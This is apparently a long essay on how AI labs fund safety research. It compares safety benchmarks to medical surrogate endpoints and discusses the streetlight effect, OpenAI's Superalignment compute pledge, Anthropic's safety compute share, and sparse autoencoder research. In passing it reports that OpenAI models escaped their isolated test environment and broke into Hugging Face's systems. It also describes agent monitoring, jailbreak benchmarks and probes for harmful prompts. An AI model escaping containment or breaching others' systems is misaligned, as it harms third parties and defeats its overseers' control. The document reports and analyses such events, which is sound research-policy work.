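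Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on promising surrogate results and confirm the benefit later. Over half of the cancer drugs approved this way turned out not to improve survival or quality of life, according to Forrest (2024) in *Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit*. Two-thirds of all cancer drugs approved between 1992 and 2019 were approved on surrogates, according to UCSF's *Study methods make the drug pipeline, and the methods are lacking*. Researchers have since shown that a third of those drugs help patients live longer or better, and some of the unproven ones may too.

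The time saved can also be modest. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* examined cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2017. According to the limbic, it estimated that measuring how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, instead of waiting for survival results, would shorten a study by 11 months on average. But the estimate covers only drugs that reached the market. A surrogate should save much more time in prevention and early-stage cancer, where companies run few trials.

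### Safety benchmarks as surrogates

Safety researchers also have an early measurement, the safety benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks meant to measure how truthful, unbiased or resistant to misuse a model is. A lab can run one in a few hours and compare the score with last year's, so a research director can see progress without waiting to find out whether the model harms anyone. If returns that are easy to see attract money, good benchmarks should attract money to safety research, as blood counts did to leukaemia research.

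*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many popular benchmarks might do the opposite. The paper combined the results of 12 capability tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks. In the table below, 100 percent means that a safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score, and −100 percent means the reverse order. A higher safety score always means a safer result.

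| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | avoiding social stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
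| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 68 percent with each other, so the first three benchmarks were hardly distinguishable from capability tests. Overall, about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability and training compute. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

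A lab could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, so a director who judged safety work by that score might reasonably conclude that more scaling was the best safety investment. While a bad surrogate endpoint in medicine wastes money on drugs that do not work, a bad safety benchmark could lead a lab to fund scaling, which competes with safety research for compute.

One could reply that larger models really are more truthful and that the benchmark measures this correctly. Ren and colleagues largely accepted this, and argued that if scaling will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. By their reasoning, the most useful benchmarks are those on which scaling does not improve scores, such as tests of jailbreaks and sycophancy. But they warned that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. They also left out areas with no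 well-established benchmarks, including transparency, so their results show little about interpretability.

Newer studies have confirmed some of this and found other problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks described as measuring the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. The results were much the same for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues cautioned that two sound benchmarks could give different results because a concept such as bias may have several parts.

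They also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

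Labs increasingly need to test agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, and the scores on these tests can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions show unsafe behaviour. The main score combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, even though they could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

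Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of harmless records as harmless. Because AgentHarm's main score does not count refusals separately, a model that attempts a harmful task and fails can look as safe as one that declines. More encouragingly, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test. The sample was small, but the result suggests that benchmarks can agree when they measure the same specific behaviour.

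*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes many safety scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Researchers turn a broad idea of safety into a set of test scenarios, then reduce a model's behaviour in those scenarios to a number. Blood counts in leukaemia are a much more direct proxy, and doctors could check them against how long patients lived. To validate a safety benchmark the same way, researchers would have to show that models with better scores caused less harm after release. They could try this for common harms, such as bad medical advice, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

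### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug company loses patent time during a long trial, while an AI lab that delays a model for safety research risks losing its lead. Unlike a drug company, which knows when its patent will expire, the lab cannot know when a rival will overtake it. Changing patent law would not help the lab, but subsidies and reliable early measures of safety still could.

Budish and colleagues did not model races between firms. When one lab falls behind, another usually gains some of its customers, so the lab loses more from the delay than society does. A lab could therefore be too reluctant to wait even if its managers were patient and its business did not rely on patents.

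Drug companies also have a reason to finish their trials, because the FDA won't let them sell a new drug without evidence that it works. An AI lab can often release a model before its safety research is finished, or even after cancelling that research. And a successful 18-year cancer trial gives the company a drug to sell, while alignment research that succeeds after 18 years might not produce anything a lab could charge for separately.

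## An experiment in which knowing one good option reduced exploration

Economists call the habit of searching where information is already available the streetlight effect, after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, though he dropped them elsewhere. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, studied it with a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and records of genetics research. Their experiment is the closest direct test of whether knowing the value of one option draws people away from options of unknown value. Unlike the projects in the cancer research, every option in the experiment took equally long, so delay could not explain the choices.

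### Five people and five projects

In the model, several people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. They know how common each value is, but not what any particular project is worth. Everyone chooses once in each of two turns. During a turn, people can see which projects others have picked, but they learn what those projects are worth only when the turn ends. Any number of people can pick the same project and each receive its full value. Everyone is risk-neutral and wants the largest total value over the two turns.

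An example with values that Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70 percent chance of being worth 0, a 10 percent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average.

Suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. A person who picks it twice gets 12. A person who tries an unknown project first gives up 2.4 on average in the first turn. In return there is a 20 percent chance of finding a project worth 15, which would add 9 in the second turn, so exploring brings back only 1.8 on average. The sensible choice is the known project. Everyone makes it, and the group earns 60. In general, people stay with the known project if

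M − E > p × (H − M)

where M is the value of the known project, E is the average value of an unknown one, H is the highest possible value and p is the chance that an unknown project has it.

Now suppose one project is still worth 6 but nobody knows it. All five projects look the same, so each person tries a different one to learn as much as they can. In the first turn, one person gets 6 and the other four get 3.6 each on average. There is a 59 percent chance that at least one of those four finds a project worth 15, and in the second turn everyone moves to the best project found. The group earns about 77 on average, 28 percent more than when it knew which project was worth 6.

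The group loses out because of the capture problem that Levinthal and March described. The first person to try an unknown project gives up 2.4, while the chance of a discovery is worth 1.8 to each of the five people, for a total of 9. A single owner who collected the earnings from all five projects would send people to the unknown ones even after learning about the 6.

The trap exists only when the chance of a 15 is within a certain range. At 5 percent, the whole group would do better to stay with the 6, and at 25 percent, a selfish person would do better to explore.

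### The experiment

Hoelzemann and colleagues recruited 180 people from a pool of students in Vienna. In December 2024 they played online in groups of five, 20 games each. Every game had five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each gem had a 60 percent chance of being a topaz, 20 percent a ruby and 20 percent a diamond. The values changed between games. In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. In some games the players started with no information, and in others they saw what one mountain contained. The table gives the averages for the main experiment, which had 480 games.

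| What players saw at the start | Unknown mountains explored | Found a diamond, if there was one | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Seeing a topaz made little difference and seeing a diamond helped a lot, but seeing a ruby more than halved the chance of finding a diamond. It also cut the group's earnings by about 5 percent compared with seeing nothing, after the economists adjusted for differences between sessions and gem values. The loss came in the second turn, when groups that saw a ruby earned about €8 less than uninformed groups. In the first turn they had earned about €4.80 more, so anyone who judged by early results would have concluded that the information helped.

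The players explored more than the model predicts. With these gem values, a risk-neutral player who saw a ruby should always have taken it, yet groups tried almost half of the unknown mountains. Attitudes to risk explain some of this. The most risk-averse quarter of players were 13 percentage points less likely than the rest to start with an unknown mountain, which fits Holmström's argument about cautious managers.

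In the main experiment players did not compete, since all five could take the same ruby. Hoelzemann and colleagues also ran two smaller versions in which they did. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could profit from it, seeing a ruby no longer had a clear effect on earnings. Seeing one still seemed to lower the chance of finding a diamond, by about 24 percentage points, though the statistical evidence was weak. When only the first player was paid, seeing a ruby made no difference to exploration, because everyone else had to go elsewhere.

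Rivalry of this kind would push AI labs to explore, but how strongly depends on how much a lab loses by following the others. Several labs now earn large sums from similar models, so a latecomer to scaling can still earn something. Rivalry would also push labs towards other things they could sell, which might not include safety research.

### Genes that looked promising

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genes that cause disease. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, in which people have extremely low HDL cholesterol. Researchers studied APOA1 further and did not find the real cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, eight years before the cause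 of Tangier disease, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

To see whether this was typical, the economists used a database that scores how strongly the evidence links each gene to each of more than 5,000 diseases. They compared diseases for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene by 2000 with those that had only weak leads. Diseases with a promising gene were about 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019, meaning a gene with a score in the top tenth. (The paper's abstract gives 16 points, but the main result for all diseases is 11.) Breakthroughs also came 1.7 years later on average. The gap again depended on competition. It was 17 points for diseases that few research groups studied, and there was no clear gap for those that many groups studied.

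The size of the effect is uncertain. The database scored a gene partly by how many studies and other sources supported the link, so a gene could look moderately promising because people had kept working on it. When the economists used scores from 2015 instead of 2020, the gap shrank to about 5 points.

They also tried to test whether the effect was causal by using the fact that researchers tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, because these are easier to study. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be moderately promising. This method produced a gap of 60 points, but the comparison group included diseases for which scientists had already found an excellent gene by 2000, which inflates the figure.

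Researchers in many fields may be drawn to topics where data is already available. According to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, scientific research that uses AI covers a range of topics nearly 5 percent narrower than research that does not, because AI tends to be applied where data is plentiful.

### Is scaling a ruby or a diamond?

Scaling laws gave AI labs a good idea of how much one option, scaling, was worth. Whether this did any harm depends on how good that option was. If scaling is the best way to make models more capable, labs were right to concentrate on it, like the players who saw a diamond. Scaling is less likely to be the best way to make models safe, since, as Amodei said, more compute does not determine what a model's values should be.

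The experiment shows that information can change behaviour by itself, because players facing the same odds explored widely when they had not seen the ruby. But predictability and poor capture were both needed to leave the group worse off. The experiment does not show that people prefer a predictable option to an uncertain one that is worth more to them, because the ruby was worth more than an average unknown mountain.

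This makes the result a better guide to the whole industry than to any one lab. A research director can order some teams to explore, and the lab keeps much of what they find, whereas separate labs can't give each other orders and each can hope to copy the others' discoveries. If labs keep their discoveries secret, waiting for someone else to explore becomes less attractive, but each discovery also does less good.

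The stakes were also low. Players earned €15.40 on average and did not risk their careers. Missing a diamond harmed nobody outside the game, whereas missing a safety discovery could harm people who had no say in a lab's budget.

### Has AI research narrowed?

If the streetlight effect were strong in AI, researchers would probably have crowded into fewer topics once scaling laws became known. Sutskever's remark that there are now more companies than ideas suggests they did, but measurements of published research are less clear.

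Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before publication. They sorted the papers into 557 topics and measured diversity in several ways. One measure was how evenly the papers were spread across topics. Another also included how different the topics were, by multiplying each pair of topics' shares of the papers by the distance between them and adding up the results. Both measures rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Some of the researchers' checks showed a decline.

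Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws only in 2020, so those laws cannot have caused the levelling off. A more likely cause is the success of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks trained on large datasets), which was also a method that everyone could see working.

Klinger and colleagues also found that papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest. Companies did more work on advertising, recommendation systems and efficient use of chips, and less on health and ethics. But they also did more than their share of research on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model), which is a safety problem. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the institutions with the least diverse research, alongside Google and Microsoft.

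More recently, *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,000 AI papers with published code and found that academic teams covered more topics than teams with company authors. Mixed teams chose topics much as company teams did. Companies may influence their academic partners, or they may choose partners who already share their interests.

Studies of the whole field disagree about when it began to narrow. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,000 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. The topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal afterwards. So in their data, research was already concentrating in the years when Klinger and colleagues found it growing more diverse. The two groups used different collections of papers, which may explain the disagreement.

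More recently, in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted papers at five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year were about language models. In 2025, 3,720 were, almost a fifth of that year's total. They concluded that research was concentrating on fewer themes, most clearly at ACL, a conference on language processing, where the number of papers on some older topics had fallen.

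*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of pairs of papers published between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, while papers in mathematics and physics did not. Bekkerman and colleagues attributed the computer science trend to the field's convergence on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. But their sample covered all of computer science, which would look more uniform as AI took up more of it, even if AI research stayed as varied as before. The trend also slowed slightly after 2021, though it should have sped up then if scaling laws had a strong effect.

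Even so, some safety research has grown. Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Those 100 papers were only about 0.5 percent of the 2025 total, but their share had more than doubled in a year, and they outnumbered the 63 papers on scaling laws. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, describes a shift away from model scale and basic perception tasks towards safety, agents and models that handle several kinds of data.

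Paper counts are a poor guide to budgets, though. An interpretability paper that needed a few chips for a week counts as much as a paper on a training run that used thousands for months, and labs do not publish everything they do. Safety's share of published research could therefore grow while its share of the labs' compute shrinks.

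## Compute promised and disclosed for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to guess how a lab divides its compute, but OpenAI promised a share for safety in 2023 and Anthropic reported one in 2026. The two figures are percentages of different totals, and both need qualification.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that OpenAI would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem "over the next four years".

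Leike and Sutskever's plan needed a lot of compute because they wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale to help align more powerful systems. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and admitted that they might fail, so this was exploratory research with an unusually large amount of compute. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new one.

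The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave a fuller account in Fortune, based on interviews with about six people who knew the Superalignment team's work. They all said the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and between reviews teams could ask for extra compute, which staff called flex compute. Senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team still published experiments on using a weaker model to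 control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name.

That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years, and was keeping this commitment. It said it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team.

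The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since Leike and Sutskever wrote that they expected many teams to contribute. But they promised the compute specifically for aligning superintelligent systems, and described this work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's letter to the senators did not distinguish between the two kinds of work.

In 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation. If that figure counts chips or chip-hours, the team's share of the actual computation was even smaller, because older chips are slower.

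### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Newspaper coverage was no clearer. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", as if the four years referred to the supply of chips rather than the period in which OpenAI would use the compute.

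The wording matters because OpenAI promised a share of a fixed amount of compute while its total was growing fast. Suppose that in July 2023 a lab has secured enough compute to use 100 units a year, and that its total then quadruples every year. The table shows how many units safety would receive under each interpretation.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Safety's share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
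| All the lab's compute | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | |
| 20 percent of each year's compute | 20 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 | 20% |
| 20 percent of the 2023 level, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.9% |
| 5 percent of the 2023 level, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 1 percent of the 2023 level for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.2% |

In this example, someone who took the promise to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute would expect safety to receive 1,700 units, but OpenAI could argue that it had kept the promise by providing 20.

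Fourfold annual growth is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the compute used for the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of four to five a year, though a lab's total supply need not grow at the same rate as its biggest run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports slightly slower growth for data centres. The record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. If a lab's supply grew 3.3-fold a year and it gave safety 20 units every year, safety would have received 1.6 percent of the four-year total. OpenAI's supply grew quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that the company was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year before.

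The size of the pledge also depends heavily on what OpenAI meant by "secured". If OpenAI was counting chips it had ordered but not yet received, the total was larger than the compute it could use in July 2023, and the 20 percent share would have been larger too.

Superalignment existed only during the first of the four years. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent for the team, if right, fits only the interpretation in which OpenAI provides most of the compute at the end, too late for the team to use it. OpenAI could still meet the commitment as it described it to the senators. In the example, a lab that gave safety nothing for three years could provide all 20 units in the fourth by setting aside 0.3 percent of that year's compute.

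### Why the team went short

Most of the people Kahn interviewed blamed company politics for the refusals, and none said that OpenAI's leaders refused the requests because alignment results were hard to forecast. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the compute problems got worse after that, because Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win its share. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, the board crisis can't be the whole explanation. Leike blamed the company's preference for products, which is closer to an argument about competition and revenue.

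Some signs suggest that predictability mattered too. A team with a four-year goal had to compete for compute every three months against projects that could show results in that time. Holmström expected managers to favour early results in this situation. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe. If the argument about legible returns is right, we would expect this preference for quick feedback, but someone with no budget to defend could also reasonably think it is a good way to do science.

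OpenAI had already tried Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of separating hard-to-measure work from easy-to-measure work. Superalignment was a separate team with its own leaders and a public promise of resources. But its compute still came out of the company's general budget, and the managers who divided that budget were also responsible for the next model.

Kahn's account covers only the safety team, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI also turned down compute requests from researchers with untested ideas for training better models. Comparing the two groups would help separate predictability from the other possible causes.

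### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures about its own research, including how it divided its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company wanted to report this division because it shows where a developer is putting its effort and because compute is one of the easiest parts of AI research for an outsider to verify.

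Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety research in the week of July 13 to 20, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic considered this a conservative estimate, partly because it excluded work that made models both safer and more capable, as well as compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. Anthropic also argued that the percentage is a poor measure of its total safety effort, since safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model.

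News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of Anthropic's research compute overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, whether or not that research concerned safety.

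The 6 percent leaves out the compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with a share of a lab's total compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way for labs to report all their compute. In their invented example, a lab uses 64 percent of its compute on capability research, 4 percent on research that does little or nothing for capabilities, and 4 percent on safeguard classifiers. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the non-capability research were about safety, the lab could truthfully report that safety gets 4 percent of its compute, 6 percent of its research compute, or, counting the classifiers, 8 percent of its compute.

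The boundary between safety and capability research is also partly a matter of choice. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, agree that doubtful cases should count as capability research. They are designing rules to slow AI development, so they worry most about a lab disguising capability research as something else. This is sensible for that purpose, but it would understate a lab's safety effort. Training a model to be honest, for example, may also make it more useful to customers, and would then count as capability research. Anthropic's decision to leave out work with both benefits also understates its safety effort, though it makes it harder for the company to inflate the figure.

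Data from a single week cannot show whether the share is rising or falling. The week might also have been unusual, since starting or finishing one large training run could change every percentage. Anthropic called the measurements a prototype and plans to give outside evaluators enough access to its systems and data to check them. Comparing labs would also require shared definitions.

### A small share of a growing total

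If a lab's research compute quadruples every year and safety research keeps a 6 percent share, the compute for safety research also quadruples every year. Safety research would have less compute after one year only if its share fell below 1.5 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If that share held in 2026, the 6 percent of research compute that went to safety would be about 3.6 percent of all compute spending, or around $360 million of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent in the third quarter. That is not far below the company's total compute spending in 2023. The estimate would be too high if customers now use a larger share of Anthropic's compute, or if the week in July was unusually good for safety research. Still, Anthropic's safety researchers are very unlikely to have less compute than they did three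 years ago.

Anthropic expects to buy much more compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. This total covers compute for every purpose, so safety's share can't be worked out from it. If safety research kept a 3.6 percent share, it would receive almost $30 billion.

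According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building the next AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Good forecasts may make it easier to commit $800 billion, but fear of losing to rivals is a reason to spend the money even without good forecasts.

Whether a growing amount of compute is enough depends on the research. A team studying small models might manage well with a fixed amount, and Sutskever argued in 2025 that good ideas usually need little compute. In 2023, however, he and Leike had proposed running automated researchers on a vast scale, and a team doing that would need more compute as the systems it studied grew. Experiments on a lab's newest models would also need more, because a model with more parameters takes more computation to run, train and examine. If the compute needed for each experiment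 also quadrupled every year, a safety team with a constant share of the lab's compute could run no more experiments than before.

### Monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in

The Superalignment team's work was exploratory. Labs also do operational safety work, which protects their existing models and systems, for example by monitoring AI agents and blocking dangerous requests. OpenAI greatly expanded this kind of work in 2026.

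In July of that year, some of OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, after strong results from an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of risk for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). It also began monitoring its riskiest work, which adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of that work. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

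This 20 percent is unrelated to the 20 percent OpenAI promised in 2023. If the monitoring covered a quarter of the company's compute, it would add 5 percent to the total. That would be more than the 1 to 2 percent the Superalignment team reportedly received. OpenAI agreed to the monitoring within weeks of the break-in.

The difference fits the idea that labs fund safety work more readily when they can see what it achieves. Monitoring produces numbers straight away. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's system checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system selects about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection and passes roughly 50 of them to human reviewers. A manager can track these figures from month to month, but they have the same weakness as a surrogate endpoint in medicine. They count the actions the systems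 caught but not any dangerous ones they missed.

But monitoring also protects the lab. Another break-in could damage OpenAI's reputation and delay its products, so the company keeps much of the benefit of preventing one. A lab that cared only about how much of the benefit it kept, and not about how predictable the returns were, would make the same choice. OpenAI's willingness to stop a large training run also shows that scaling does not always take priority. A forecast of the run's results did not outweigh the company's doubts that it could carry out the work safely.

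Some safety research falls between the exploratory and the operational. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, because this was a research problem and "progress may be hard to predict". Anthropic finished in October, almost three months early.

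Anthropic was therefore willing to fund safety research with an uncertain result, but it could test success by comparing its system's findings with the outsiders'. Leike and Sutskever had no such test, so success would be much harder to report at a quarterly budget review. They wrote that solving their problem would include convincing other researchers that they had solved it.

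## Interpretability research and attempts to make safety work scale

In 2024 interpretability researchers gained a measure that improved predictably as they spent more compute, which safety research usually lacks. The measure was for sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily read. Google DeepMind has since lowered the priority of this work, and Anthropic has turned its interpretability team towards more immediate problems. Researchers at Anthropic have also tried to make safety work scale more directly, by having AI models do the research.

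### How sparse autoencoders work

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Individual activations are usually hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones.

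A sparse autoencoder tries to unfold them. It turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one token, and then rebuilds the original activations from those few. In one common design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λn

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, n is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second forces the autoencoder to manage with few features. Ideally each feature then stands for something a person can name, such as a question mark or a request for something dangerous. Researchers do not tell the autoencoder which concepts to find, so it may turn up some they had not thought of.

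In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. When size and training time were chosen optimally for each compute budget, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, much as a language model's does. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found similar curves in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. An interpretability team could now estimate how much more accurate its autoencoder would become with ten times the compute.

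Accuracy was only a proxy for understanding, though, and soon looked like a poor one. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers replaced one layer's activations with the rebuilt version, the language model usually became as bad at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Most papers reported this damage as a change in loss, which made it look small. By Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.24 equals losing 90 percent of the training compute. Leo Gao largely agreed, and added that researchers should also measure how well people can explain the features.

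An accurate autoencoder may also find the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs captured about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features.

### DeepMind's test

DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who published their results in March 2025, reasoned that if the method would one day help with a problem as hard as detecting deceptive models, it should already do something that simpler methods could not. They tested it on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful.

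The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one asking for synonyms of the key words in a harmful prompt. Smith and colleagues expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to do better on the new prompts, because they would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

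Instead, the ordinary linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, and retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A full linear probe also scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts when it used activations rebuilt by the autoencoders, so the autoencoders were losing relevant information.

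The team then lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. Other groups' failures also influenced this decision, including attempts to use autoencoders to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. Smith and colleagues suspected that the whole field had overinvested, since so much work made sense mainly if autoencoders were going to transform interpretability.

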